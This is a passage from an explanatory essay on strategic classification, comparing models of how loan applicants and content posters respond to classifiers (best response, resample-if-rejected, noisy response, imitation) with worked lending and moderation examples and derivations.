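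When spammers added words, the second filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A spammer would rarely send an obvious spam message unaltered, so an unaltered message that looks like spam is probably legitimate. This inference depends on the model's assumption that only spammers alter their messages, and it would be much weaker on a platform where people also reword harmless posts after a rejection.

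In Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), the owner of an email filter commits to it first, and senders then respond. Hardt and colleagues' game has the same order of moves, and Levanon and Rosenfeld's *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) cites both papers as sources of strategic classification. Brückner and Scheffer argue that worst-case assumptions are often too pessimistic. For example, a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details is in conflict with the email provider, but his gain isn't exactly the provider's loss.

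Ehrenberg and colleagues apply this reasoning to images. They keep the attacker's fixed radius but specify which mistakes he profits from. If he profits from all of them, the method is adversarial training, and if he profits from none, it is ordinary training. Anything in between they call strategic training. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In one set of tests, the attackers profited only when an animal passed for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal. The figures are the percentages of photographs that one type of neural network classified correctly:

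| Training method | No attack | Attacker who wants animal–vehicle confusions | Attacker who wants any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 13.3 points, partly because it guarded against confusions that this attacker had no interest in causing. Strategic training, which used a rough guess about his motives, recovered 5.3 of those points and also protected better against him. But if the guess was wrong and he wanted to cause any mistake at all, strategic training did 12.1 points worse than adversarial training.

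The benefit was smaller when the attacker wanted the classifier to confuse members of the same group, such as by labelling a dog as a cat. Strategic training then reached 52.5%, compared with 49.6% for adversarial training, and it was slightly worse on unaltered photographs. Attacks that aim at any mistake also tend to produce this kind of confusion, so knowing the motive ruled out fewer possible attacks. In moderation and lending, nearly everyone wants acceptance, so the motive is much easier to guess than in an attack on an image classifier.

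### When the change is real

Paying off a debt lowers the debt figure on the application and leaves the borrower more money to repay the new loan. Some loan officers at the European bank apparently left debts off the application instead, which lowered the figure without giving the borrower any more money for repayments.

Suppose the score in the example now measures something real, so that anyone who raises it to 60 becomes qualified. With a cut-off of 60, applicants who start between 50 and 60 move up, the bank correctly accepts them, and the qualified share of the population rises from 40% to 50%. A cut-off of 70 also produces no mistakes, but only people who were already qualified respond to it. A bank that mistook improvement for gaming and set the cut-off at 70 would therefore lose a tenth of the population as good customers, and it could not detect this loss from its error rate.

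Qualification is usually a matter of degree. Shrivastava and colleagues model the chance of a good outcome as rising gradually with a person's score, and assume that anyone who moves to a new score gets the same chance as people who had that score before anyone moved. They prove that, with one feature, the best cut-off under these assumptions lies between the best cut-off when nobody moves and the best cut-off against pure gaming.

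For instance, suppose the chance of repaying follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve through 27% at a score of 55, 50% at 60 and 73% at 65, and applicants can again gain up to 10 points. The best cut-off is 60 if nobody changes their score, 70 if all gains come from gaming, and about 68 if the improvement is real. With real improvement, the error rate is 5.2% at a cut-off of 68, 5.3% at 70 and 9.1% at 60. This fits Shrivastava and colleagues' more general conclusion that a classifier designed for gaming is a better substitute for the right one than a classifier designed for people who never respond.

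The result assumes that higher values of a feature never make a good outcome less likely, that everyone knows the classifier, and that everyone faces the same constant costs. The most demanding assumption is that people who change their features become as likely to have a good outcome as those who already had those features. This fails when parents buy books only to get a child admitted. The experiments can't test this assumption because they simulate people's responses.

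### Causal features

Whether a change is a real improvement depends largely on which feature changes. A *causal feature* affects the label, while a *spurious feature* is correlated with it only because a third factor influences both. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives income as a possible cause of repayment and education as a possible spurious feature, with socioeconomic status influencing both education and repayment. But education may well raise income, which would make it a cause too, so the two kinds of feature can be hard to tell apart. The division resembles the one between non-strategic and strategic features, but it doesn't depend on how easily a feature can be changed.

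*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) combines a model of how people respond with a causal model of the outcome, so that a designer can distinguish rules that encourage gaming from rules that encourage improvement. According to Góis and colleagues, its main lesson is that the designer has to find out which features cause the outcome in order to encourage improvement.

In Góis and colleagues' own first result, a bank cannot observe everything relevant about its applicants. Suppose some applicants have family who would help with repayments and are qualified at a score of 55, while the rest are qualified only at 65. The bank doesn't know who has such help, so it can't tell which applicants between 55 and 65 are qualified. It sets the cut-off at 65. If applicants can really improve by 10 points, everyone in that range moves up to 65, where all are qualified. Everyone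 below 55 is unqualified and stays rejected, so the bank makes no mistakes.

The rule also works if applicants can move further than estimated, but not if they can move less. If they can improve by 15 points, those who start at 50 or above reach 65 and are then qualified. When applicants were gaming instead of improving, the same extra reach caused errors at the cut-off of 70. If applicants can improve by only 5 points, those from 55 to 60 stay where they are, and the bank wrongly rejects the ones with family help.

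The general theorem gives the same guarantee for classifiers that use only causal features, under strict conditions. The causal features and the hidden factor must completely determine the outcome, increasing anything beneficial must never worsen it, and the hidden factor must matter only within a limited range. Everyone in that range must also be able to leave it with manageable effort. Góis and colleagues list the last two conditions as limitations of their analysis. The first condition is also doubtful in lending, since a borrower can lose her job for reasons no bank could have known about.

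Their second result drops most of these conditions and lets chance affect the outcome. If a classifier is trained only on causal features before anyone responds, its expected loss afterwards has a limit however people move, but there is no such limit if it also uses spurious features. The loss here is cross-entropy, which grows without bound as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The classifier with the limit can still have the higher loss, because spurious features carry information about the hidden factor and discarding them lowers accuracy. A bank whose applicants hardly respond may prefer to keep those features.

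In simulations with one causal and one spurious feature, the best classifier gave less weight to the spurious feature as users became able to make larger changes, and eventually ignored it. Góis and colleagues also report similar results with real values for the observed features, but they simulated users' responses there too.

They also consider whether applicants lose when a bank anticipates their behaviour. In the gaming example, when the cut-off rises from 60 to 70, the unqualified applicants between 50 and 60 lose an average net benefit of 5, and the qualified applicants between 60 and 70 are worse off by an average of 5. But a borrower who defaults can lose her home. If an unaffordable loan does more than 10 worth of harm to the person who gets it, applicants as a whole are better off with the stricter rule. This matches the general condition that Góis and colleagues derive. However,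 only the people who avoid a default benefit, and the qualified applicants are still worse off.

### Edits after a mistaken rejection

A user whose harmless post was blocked by a model has the same incentive as one whose abusive post was blocked, and may make the same edit. If posts are judged by the original's true label, as in Hardt and colleagues' game, publishing the reworded harmless post is correct and the edit has fixed the platform's mistake, while publishing the reworded abusive post is an error. An operator that treats every edit after a rejection as an attack assumes that every rejection was correct.

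This matters most when the platform labels its training data. If it gives a reworded post the same label as the original, that label has to come from a more reliable source than the classifier's rejection, such as a human reviewer. Otherwise, when the classifier has wrongly rejected a harmless post, the retrained model learns to block both wordings. Adversarial training with the same wrong label would teach it to block every wording within the radius.

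A lender may reject some qualified applicants by design. With a cut-off of 70, the bank rejects qualified applicants who score between 60 and 70 and relies on them to raise their scores. In the example with family help, an applicant who was qualified at 58 has to reach 65 before the bank will lend to her. Her improvement is real, but she didn't need it to repay the loan. If the bank penalised these applicants for manipulation, or if they gave up, good borrowers would stay rejected and the stricter rule would lose the accuracy that justified it.

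## Choosing a model of how users respond

To predict what data a new classifier will bring in, an operator must assume how users will respond to it. The possible assumptions range from best response, in which users know the classifier and optimise against it, to the resample-if-rejected (RIR) model, in which rejected users replace their features at random. In models between these extremes, users learn the rule from examples, prepare for several possible rules, or copy successful applicants.

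The assumption about how users respond affects what the operator should do. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 removes every error if applicants best-respond, but makes the results slightly worse if they redraw their scores at random.

### The resample-if-rejected procedure

Mofakhami and colleagues generate each record in three steps:

1. Draw a submission with features x from the base distribution.
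2. Reject it with probability g(f(x)), where f(x) is the deployed model's prediction.
3. If the submission passes, record it. If it fails, record a fresh draw from the base distribution instead.

With a strict cut-off, g is 1 for every score below the cut-off and 0 for the rest. In Mofakhami and colleagues' credit simulation, g rises steadily with the predicted risk of default.

The procedure was designed with reworded posts in mind. But if step 3 replaces all the features, the new record amounts to somebody else's post. Another version therefore redraws only the strategic features. In the simulation, a rejected applicant keeps her income but takes the number of credit lines and any other strategic features from another applicant picked at random.

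The analysis of this version requires the strategic features to be independent of the others. That is doubtful in lending, since people with higher incomes probably have more credit lines. Independence is even less plausible in moderation, because the words of a random post would not make the same point as the blocked one. RIR captures how hard it is to predict a new wording, but not that the wording keeps the original meaning.

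The procedure also simplifies behaviour by adding the fresh draw to the records without a second decision, although the model might reject it as well. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a cut-off of 60, 60% of first submissions fail, and 60% of their replacements also score below 60. So 36% of the records are resubmissions that the bank would turn down if it judged them.

The draw is also random rather than aimed at acceptance, so an applicant rejected with seven credit lines may come back with ten. In the model, everyone who is rejected tries again, whereas users in Twitter's experiment abandoned 9% of the flagged replies.

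### How redrawing differs from best response

Under RIR, users need to know only the decision, and the induced distribution depends on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. Two neural networks with different weights but identical outputs therefore induce the same distribution. This makes sense when institutions keep their models private.

Under best response with an all-or-nothing payoff, only people near the cut-off change their features, and they do so before the decision, whereas under RIR people change their features only after the classifier has rejected them, however low they scored.

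Simulated best responses change a real person's features by formula, which can produce a person who could not exist. For instance, subtracting 0.8 from a number of credit lines leaves a fraction of a line. Kehrenberg and colleagues see RIR as an answer to this practical problem. It uses only values that real people had, but when it redraws only some of the features, it can still produce an odd combination, such as a student with a retired executive's credit cards.

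The last difference is how smoothly the data change with the model. Under best response, a tenth of the population ends up exactly at the cut-off, so raising the cut-off from 60 to 61 moves that whole cluster to 61. Under redrawing, the same change affects only the 1% of people who score between 60 and 61, so about 1% of the records change.

Mofakhami and colleagues prove a general version of this for g(f(x)) = f(x) + δ, with predictions between 0 and 1 − δ. For any two models f and f′,

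χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ (1/δ) · E[ (f(x) − f′(x))² ]

The left side is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far apart the two induced distributions are. The right side averages the squared difference in predictions over the base distribution. If δ is 0.5 and the predictions typically differ by 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.02. Under best response, the divergence has no such limit, because it is infinite when one model creates a cluster at a point where the other does not.

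The drawback of this smoothness is that δ is also the lowest chance of rejection any applicant faces. At δ = 0.9, one of the values used in the simulation, the bank rejects at least 90% of even its safest applicants.

### Redrawing in the score example

Suppose again that applicants are qualified if their original score is at least 60, and that a new score doesn't change whether they are qualified. This time, each rejected applicant draws one new score at random from 0 to 100, and the bank applies the same cut-off to it, a second decision that RIR leaves out.

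At a cut-off of 60, all the unqualified applicants, who make up 60% of the population, fail at first. On the second attempt, 40% of them draw a score of 60 or more, so the bank wrongly accepts 24% of the population. At a cut-off of 70, only 30% of the unqualified pass on the second attempt, which is 18% of the population. But the qualified applicants between 60 and 70 now fail at first as well, and 70% of them fail again. The bank therefore wrongly rejects another 7% of the population, which brings its total error to 25%.

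For any cut-off from 60 upwards, write u for the cut-off divided by 100. The share of wrong decisions is

0.6(1 − u) + (u − 0.6)u = u² − 1.2u + 0.6

This is lowest at u = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. For cut-offs below 60, the share is 0.6 − u², which grows as the cut-off falls, so the lowest share any cut-off can give is 24%.

| Cut-off | Error with best response | Error with one redraw |
|---|---|---|
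| 50 | 20% | 35% |
| 60 | 10% | 24% |
| 65 | 5% | 24.25% |
| 70 | 0% | 25% |
| 80 | 10% | 28% |

Raising the cut-off to 70 works when applicants best-respond, because their final scores still depend on their original ones, and nobody who began below 60 can reach 70. A redrawn score is independent of the original, so no cut-off on it can separate qualified from unqualified applicants. If the bank linked each applicant's attempts and ignored the second, it would make no errors at a cut-off of 60. This assumes that the first decision is always right.

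### The case against exact best response

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that exact best response describes most people badly and leads institutions to set harsh rules. Its evidence first concerns the shape of the data. If users best-respond to a yes-or-no decision, the data must have a jump at the cut-off and an empty zone just below it, like the gap between 50 and 60 in the score example.

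Real data often show neither a gap just below the cut-off nor a cluster of people at it. American credit scores from 2003 ran from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly used 620 as the cut-off for prime loans. The distribution still looks continuous, with people at every level. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy fake reviews near a rounding point. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite Anderson and Magruder's finding that the ratings have no significant jump there.

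Neither case is conclusive. Lenders use different cut-offs and look at more than the credit score, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, and this would blur a cluster. The Yelp result could also mean that few restaurants buy reviews.

A third example shows that clusters do appear when people know the cut-off and can set the score exactly. Scores in New York's high school exit exams used to cluster at the pass mark because the teachers who graded the exams nudged students over it. The cluster disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. Students still wanted to pass, but they could only study harder. The loan officers at the European bank were more like the teachers than the students, since they could enter new figures and see the rating at once.

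Two common refinements of best response don't remove the gap. If changing features is harder for some people than for others, that affects who moves but not where they stop. If people settle for a nearly optimal change, some overshoot, but nobody stops short, because a change that doesn't win acceptance takes effort and brings no benefit. In the Kenyan phone experiment, however, participants both overshot and undershot, even when they could see the formula.

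Another objection concerns retraining. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with a single feature and a cut-off, a stable model exists if everyone best-responds, but not if any share of the population, however small, never responds. In the score example, a cut-off of 70 is stable if everyone responds, because the records then contain nobody between 60 and 70. If a few people never change their scores, the records include qualified applicants in that range, and retraining lowers the cut-off to 60 to admit them. Unqualified applicants then raise their scores to 60, and retraining raises the cut-off again.

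Jagadeesan and colleagues' last objection is about fairness. The *social burden* is the average cost a qualified person incurs to get accepted. They compare best response with all models in which nobody incurs a cost greater than the value of acceptance and lowering the cut-off never causes an accepted person to be rejected. Under mild assumptions, best response leads to the highest optimal cut-off among these models, and therefore the greatest social burden. The comparison excludes RIR, because a redraw from 10 to 90 would cost far more than the 10 that acceptance is worth.

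#### Adding noise

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose *noisy response* instead. Each user best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, whose parameters are θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The errors spread users out on both sides of the cut-off, which removes the jump and the gap. As σ shrinks, their behaviour approaches exact best response. An operator could estimate σ by asking a sample of users what they think the rule is.

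Suppose half the applicants in the score example believe the cut-off is 5 points lower than it is, and half believe it is 5 points higher. If the true cut-off is 70, the first half aim for 65, so the bank rejects all the qualified applicants among them who start between 60 and 70. The other half aim for 75, which those who start between 60 and 65 can't reach. The error is 7.5%, compared with only 2.5% for a cut-off anywhere between 60 and 65. The bank should therefore set a lower cut-off than it would for perfectly informed applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same in their simulations.

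#### A defence of best response

The best argument on the other side is in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), which points out that a firm that hides its classifier can't predict how users will respond, because it doesn't know what rule they think it uses. A firm that publishes its classifier gives users what they need to best-respond, and can plan for that response.

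Publishing the classifier's formula should make best response a better approximation of how users behave, but the Kenyan results suggest that publication is not enough. People who know the formula can still misjudge how much to change their features or fail to make the change. The case for assuming best response is strongest when an expert or software makes the changes.

### Users who know part of the rule

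#### Learning from examples

Ghalme and colleagues model users who apply to a lender that keeps its classifier secret. Each user sees the features of m other people and the lender's decisions on them, estimates the classifier from this data, and best-responds to the estimate. The *price of opacity* is the lender's error when users respond this way minus its error when they know the classifier.

A small error in the estimate can have a large effect. Suppose the bank's cut-off is 70 but everybody believes it is 69. The two cut-offs give different results for only 1% of the population. But applicants who start between 59 and 69 all stop at 69 and fail, and those between 69 and 70 see no need to move. The bank therefore rejects every qualified applicant between 60 and 70, a tenth of the population. It would have made no errors if it had published the cut-off. If everybody believed the cut-off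 was 71, only the 1% between 60 and 61 would miss out.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that if a lender keeps its rule secret, every applicant whose result changes would have been approved under a published rule. Some of these applicants may be unqualified, so secrecy can occasionally reduce the lender's errors. But secrecy always increases errors if the affected share of the population is more than twice the lender's error rate under the published rule.

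The test of the model used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a platform for loans between individuals, with the platform's own risk scores as labels and simulated user responses. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when users saw few examples, and still about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With 1,024 examples, most users moved in the right direction, but many did not move far enough.

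Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's records of who knew whom to trace individual cases. One simulated applicant would have got her loan with her original features. But almost all her contacts had been rejected, so she wrongly concluded that she had to change her features, and was rejected as a result. This mistake cannot occur in a model that assumes users best respond exactly to the classifier.

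#### Preparing for several possible rules

In Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, the institution announces a set of possible classifiers, Γ, and privately uses one of them. Users prepare for the worst:

x′ = argmax over x′ of [ min over h in Γ of h(x′) − α·c(x, x′) ]

Here h(x′) is a possible classifier's decision and α weights the cost. A user changes her features only if the cost of reaching a point that every classifier in the set accepts is low enough. For example, a firm might tell job applicants that the interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants who are good at only one have to prepare for the other, and some will decide that takes too much work.

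In the score example, the bank could use a cut-off of 60 and announce only that it lies between 60 and 70. Applicants below 60 can't reach 70, so they leave their scores unchanged and are rejected. Those between 60 and 70 raise their scores to 70 to be safe, although their original scores would have passed. The bank makes no errors, but qualified applicants raise their scores by as much as they did under a published cut-off of 70.

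Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the cut-off of a linear classifier can't raise the best achievable accuracy. That accuracy can rise if the institution instead announces several possible classifiers with different weights. Each has a straight boundary, but the region they all accept can have corners, so the institution can separate groups that no single straight line could. On artificial data that suited this approach, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one published classifier to 94.5% with two possible ones and 99.2% with three.

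More ambiguity is not always better. In tests on American census data with simulated responses, accuracy levelled off at a moderate level of ambiguity, even when the rules allowed more. If nobody can find a safe change, nobody changes their features, and the institution can no longer use effort to tell qualified people from unqualified ones.

The worst-case rule suits cautious people with a lot to lose. Someone who thinks the cut-off is probably 60 may risk aiming for 60, even if a range has been announced.

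#### Copying successful applicants

*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. If a lender follows this principle, an applicant can gain approval by resembling someone who was approved. In the paper's model, a user considers the accepted people she can see and changes her features to be close to those of whichever person offers the best balance of benefit and cost. If she can see no accepted people, she leaves her features unchanged.

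In this model, as in RIR, users copy features from other people, but they copy nearby people who were accepted rather than people chosen at random. Users' responses also depend on each other, because when a bank approves one member of a community, the rest have someone to imitate.

Lv and colleagues simulated imitation among users on seven datasets. Classifiers trained to withstand independent best response typically lost 2–4% in accuracy when users imitated others instead. On artificial mobile-payment data, such a classifier reached 75.9% accuracy under imitation, compared with 86.1% for one trained to withstand imitation.

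They also report that imitators got past the classifier more often than independent users did. This is surprising because independent users' exact best response considers every change an imitator could make, so with the same costs it should succeed at least as often. Imitators may do better because the imitation formula, as written, moves a user towards a visible peer even if the cost exceeds the benefit, while an independent user can decline to move. The higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that imitation is a better strategy.

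### Which model fits an operator's records

| What the records show | Model it favours |
|---|---|
| A cluster right at the cut-off and a gap below it, both of which move when the cut-off moves | Best response |
| Most changes go in the right direction, but people stop on both sides of the cut-off | Noisy response |
| Changes become more accurate as users see more decisions | Learning from examples |
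| People aim for the top of an announced range, and those who can't reach it stay put | Ambiguity |
| New values resemble those of accepted contacts, and people without such contacts don't change | Imitation |
| Only rejected users change, and their new values look like the general population's, however narrowly they failed | RIR |

The overall distribution is not enough to choose between these models. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that any induced distribution can be reproduced by some mix of individual response rules, as long as the share of positive labels stays the same. Records that link each person's attempts are much more informative, because they show where that person started.

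By these tests, the European bank's records count against RIR, because the officers' changes tended to improve the rating and their retries followed the cut-off. The officers did retry only after a failure, as in RIR, so best response with a delay, and with errors about how much to change, would describe their behavior better. The Kenyan participants who saw the formula fit noisy response. Those who didn't see it were closer to a random redraw, though the estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter.

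Twitter's edited replies suggest that users respond in different ways, since only some of the edits targeted the filter. An operator with similar records can estimate the share of users who follow each pattern and simulate all the groups together, including users who give up.

How much an operator has to find out about users also depends on the model of how they respond. If nobody goes to more trouble than acceptance is worth, only people near the possible cut-offs matter. For example, if applicants will change their scores by at most 10 points and the cut-off will be somewhere between 60 and 70, a bank needs to study only applicants who score between 50 and 80. If users redraw their features at random, the bank has to study everyone it might reject.

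When the operator can't tell from the records how users respond, it can look for a rule that does tolerably well under every plausible model. In the score example, a cut-off of 67.5 gives an error of 2.5% if applicants best-respond, 5% if they misjudge the cut-off by 5 points in either direction, and about 24.6% with one redraw. Each error is at most 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the best cut-off for that behaviour. A cut-off of 60 would be 10 percentage points worse than the best if applicants best-responded, and a cut-off of 70 would be 5 percentage points worse if they misjudged it.

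## Calculating the data distribution after one resubmission

Under RIR, an operator can calculate the new feature distribution exactly from the base distribution and the rejection probabilities. To calculate the label distribution, the operator must also make an assumption about whether a user's true label changes when she changes her features. This assumption doesn't affect the feature distribution, but it can determine whether the features still predict the label.

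### The distribution of the features

Let p(x) be the share of submissions in the base distribution that have features x, and let p_f(x) be the share after the operator deploys a model f. For continuous features, p and p_f are densities, and the reasoning is the same. A record with features x can arise in two ways.

A user may submit x and pass, which has probability p(x) · (1 − g(f(x))).

Alternatively, the model may reject some submission, whatever its features, and the replacement may happen to be x. The chance that the model rejects a random submission is the average rejection probability:

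C = E[ g(f(X)) ], with X drawn from the base distribution

The replacement does not depend on the submission it replaces, so the chance of a rejection followed by a draw of x is C · p(x). Adding the two probabilities gives the formula in Mofakhami and colleagues:

p_f(x) = p(x) · (1 − g(f(x)) + C)

The shares still add up to 1, because submissions that pass make up 1 − C of the records and replacements make up C.

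Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank, half of them with many credit lines and half with few. The bank's model rejects an applicant with many lines with probability 0.8 and one with few with probability 0.6, so C is 0.7.

| | Many lines | Few lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants before deployment | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Accepted | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Rejected | 4,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
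| The rejected applicants after redrawing | 3,500 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| Records after deployment | 4,500 | 5,500 | 10,000 |

The formula gives the same result. The share with many lines is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.45, and the share with few is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 + 0.7) = 0.55.

The bank rejected 7,000 people, but the number with many lines fell by only 500, because 2,000 of the 4,000 rejected applicants with many lines drew few, while 1,500 of the 3,000 with few lines drew many. Features become more common only if the model rejects them less often than average, so a bank that rejected each applicant with probability 0.9 would leave the distribution of features unchanged.

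The shift is also bounded. If the classifier rejects every submission with probability at least δ, the bracket in the formula lies between δ and 2 − δ. At δ = 0.9, no combination of features can become more than 10% rarer or more common.

With a strict cut-off, the change can be larger, but no features disappear. In the earlier score example with a cut-off of 60, C is 0.6, so scores below 60 become 0.6 times as common and scores above it become 1.6 times as common.

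### Redrawing only the strategic features

Now split the features into a strategic part s, such as credit lines, and a non-strategic part n, such as income. A rejected applicant keeps n and takes s from someone chosen at random. A record (s, n) arises if an applicant with those features passes, or if the model rejects an applicant with the same n and any strategic features s′, who then draws s:

p_f(s, n) = p(s, n) · (1 − g(f(s, n))) + p(s) · Σ over s′ of [ p(s′, n) · g(f(s′, n)) ]

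This formula holds whether or not income and credit lines are related. Independence enters when Mofakhami and colleagues simplify it. If s and n are independent, p(s′, n) equals p(s′) · p(n), so p(n) can move outside the sum. There it combines with p(s) to give p(s, n), again by independence. The result looks like the earlier formula:

p_f(s, n) = p(s, n) · (1 − g(f(s, n)) + C(n))

C(n) = Σ over s′ of [ p(s′) · g(f(s′, n)) ]

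C(n) is the average rejection probability among people with the same non-strategic features. It takes the place of the overall average because a low-income applicant's record can now be replaced only by another record with the same income.

To see the effect, divide the 10,000 applicants into four equal groups by income and credit lines, and let the rejection probability depend on both:

| Group | Rejection probability | Before | All features redrawn | Only credit lines redrawn |
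|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, many lines | 0.9 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,250 |
| Low income, few lines | 0.7 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| High income, many lines | 0.7 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| High income, few lines | 0.5 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2,750 |

When rejected applicants redraw all their features, the number with low incomes falls from 5,000 to 4,500, which unrealistically implies that a rejection can raise someone's income. When they redraw only their credit lines, both income groups stay at 5,000, and C(n) is 0.8 for low incomes and 0.6 for high incomes.

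The simplified formula can be badly wrong if the features are related. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 high earners and 1,000 of the 5,000 low earners have many credit lines, and the rejection probabilities are again 0.8 for many lines and 0.6 for few, whatever the income. The bank rejects 3,800 high earners. They redraw their number of credit lines from the whole population, half of which has many, so 1,900 of them end up with many. Adding the 800 with many lines whom the bank accepted at first gives 2,700 high earners with many lines. The simplified formula, using the true average rejection probability of 0.76 for high earners, gives 3,840.

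The right answer would be 3,840 if the simulation had each rejected applicant copy the credit lines of someone with the same income. Then 80% of the 3,800 rejected high earners would draw many lines again, and the simplified formula would hold without independence. This would also avoid most of the odd combinations that random swaps create. With many non-strategic features, though, exact matches would be scarce, and the simulation would have to use similar people instead.

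*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up by an overlapping team. It uses the same derivation and again assumes independence.

### Label redrawn and label kept

The earlier example had 10,000 applicants, 5,000 with many credit lines and 5,000 with few. If 30% of those with many lines default and 10% of those with few, there are 1,500 + 500 = 2,000 defaults, or 20% of all applicants. The model's only input is the number of credit lines, so within each group it rejects applicants who would default at the same rate as those who would repay.

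If the label is *redrawn*, an applicant who changes their number of credit lines takes on the default risk of their new group. The default rates stay at 30% and 10%, and only the sizes of the groups change.

If the label is *kept*, the applicant's risk moves with her. The 4,000 rejected applicants with many lines include 1,200 who will default, and the 3,000 with few lines include 300, for a total of 1,500 out of 7,000, or 21.4%. The redraw splits these people evenly without regard to their risk, so each group receives 3,500 of them, including 750 future defaulters. Adding the 300 defaulters among the accepted applicants with many lines and the 200 among those with few gives the last row:

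| | Defaults, many lines | Defaults, few lines | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 20% |
| Label redrawn | 1,350 of 4,500 (30%) | 550 of 5,500 (10%) | 19% |
| Label kept | 1,050 of 4,500 (23.3%) | 950 of 5,500 (17.3%) | 20% |

With kept labels, the gap in default rates between the two groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6. The number of credit lines explained 6.3% of the variation in defaults before deployment, and it now explains 0.6%. With redrawn labels, it explains 6.4%. The feature loses most of its signal when labels are kept because 7,000 of the 10,000 records now pair a borrower's real risk with a number of credit lines chosen at random. The remaining signal comes entirely from the 3,000 people the bank accepted at first.

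When all the features are redrawn, the general formula for kept labels is a weighted average:

p_f(y|x) = [ (1 − g(f(x))) · p(y|x) + C · r ] / (1 − g(f(x)) + C)

Here r is the share of rejected people who have label y. For many lines, the formula gives (0.2 × 30% + 0.7 × 21.4%) / 0.9 = 23.3%. Rejection moves every group's rate towards r, most strongly for the features that the model rejects most often.

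The fall in the overall default rate to 19% is a warning sign. It comes from a net 500 people moving from a group that defaults at 30% to one that defaults at 10%, which removes 100 defaults from the calculation. Actual defaults will fall this way only if having fewer credit lines helps people repay. If it doesn't, the bank will see 950 defaults among borrowers with few lines instead of the 550 it predicted.

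The bank can't tell the two cases apart from the features, because both produce 4,500 applicants with many lines and 5,500 with few. If the bank rejects everyone with probability 0.9 and the labels are kept, the feature counts don't change, but the default rates become 21% and 19%.

*Redrawn* and *kept* are the ends of a range. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) studies what happens when an institution gives rejected people a way to obtain a better decision. It calls people *compliant* if their chance of a good outcome changes to match their new features, and *defiant* if it stays the same. Defiant people may still be acting in good faith, because following a lender's advice doesn't always make someone more likely to repay. The paper also allows mixtures of the two. If half of the rejected applicants in the example are compliant, regardless of their features, the default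 rates are halfway between those in the table, at 26.7% for many lines and 13.6% for few.

### A proof for redrawn labels and an experiment with kept ones

Mofakhami and colleagues use both cases without distinguishing them. In their proof that similar models induce similar distributions, they assume that the model's predictions don't affect p(y|x), which is the label-redrawn case. In their credit simulation, they give a rejected applicant the strategic features of another record but keep her own label. When they interpret the results, they say that the network receives the same non-strategic features for any one applicant with different strategic ones, "all with the same label y". Khorsandi and colleagues make the same assumption about p(y|x) in their proof and use the same kind of credit simulation.

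The description of RIR in Kehrenberg and colleagues' survey is similarly ambiguous. In their formula, a redraw replaces the whole record, including the label. But their text describes users who swap some of their features for other people's, which would normally leave the label unchanged.

The following comparison of the proof with the experiment is original analysis, not a published result.

#### When the two agree

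Among applicants with the same non-strategic features n, those who are rejected have some default rate r(n). If they redraw their number of credit lines but keep their labels, the group added at each number of lines also defaults at rate r(n). Adding this group leaves the default rate at a given number of lines unchanged only if that rate was already r(n). The default rate therefore stays the same at every number of lines only if it was the same for all applicants with the same n to begin with.

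The proof and the experiment are therefore consistent only if the strategic features add no information about the label beyond the non-strategic features. In that case, a bank would gain nothing by using the strategic features, even before anyone responded to its model.

This condition is unlikely to hold in *Give Me Some Credit*, the public set of borrower records that Mofakhami and colleagues used. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses the same data and lists the strategic features as the number of open credit lines, the number of real estate loans, and credit line utilization. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) defines utilization as the total balance on credit cards and personal credit lines divided by the total limit, and the label as being at least 90 days late on a payment. Someone who has borrowed up to her limit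 is probably more likely to fall behind than someone with the same income and a low balance. A researcher could check by training one model with the strategic features and one without. If the first predicts better, the condition fails.

#### What the mismatch changes

Mofakhami and colleagues expect the network to learn to rely less on strategic features because training pairs each label with randomly varying values of those features. This explanation depends on labels being kept when the features change. In the example, keeping the labels reduces the gap between the groups to 6 points, but redrawing them leaves it at 20, so the data would not lead a model to discount the feature.

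The mismatch also means that Mofakhami and colleagues' bound on the chi-squared divergence can be false when labels are kept, even if the independence assumption holds.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have many credit lines and all of them default, while nobody else does. There are no other features, and δ is 0.5. Model A always rejects applicants with many credit lines, model B rejects them with probability 0.8, and both reject everyone else with probability 0.5. The predictions differ by 0.2 for a tenth of the population, so the average squared difference is 0.004. The bound is 1/δ times that, or 0.008.

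| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
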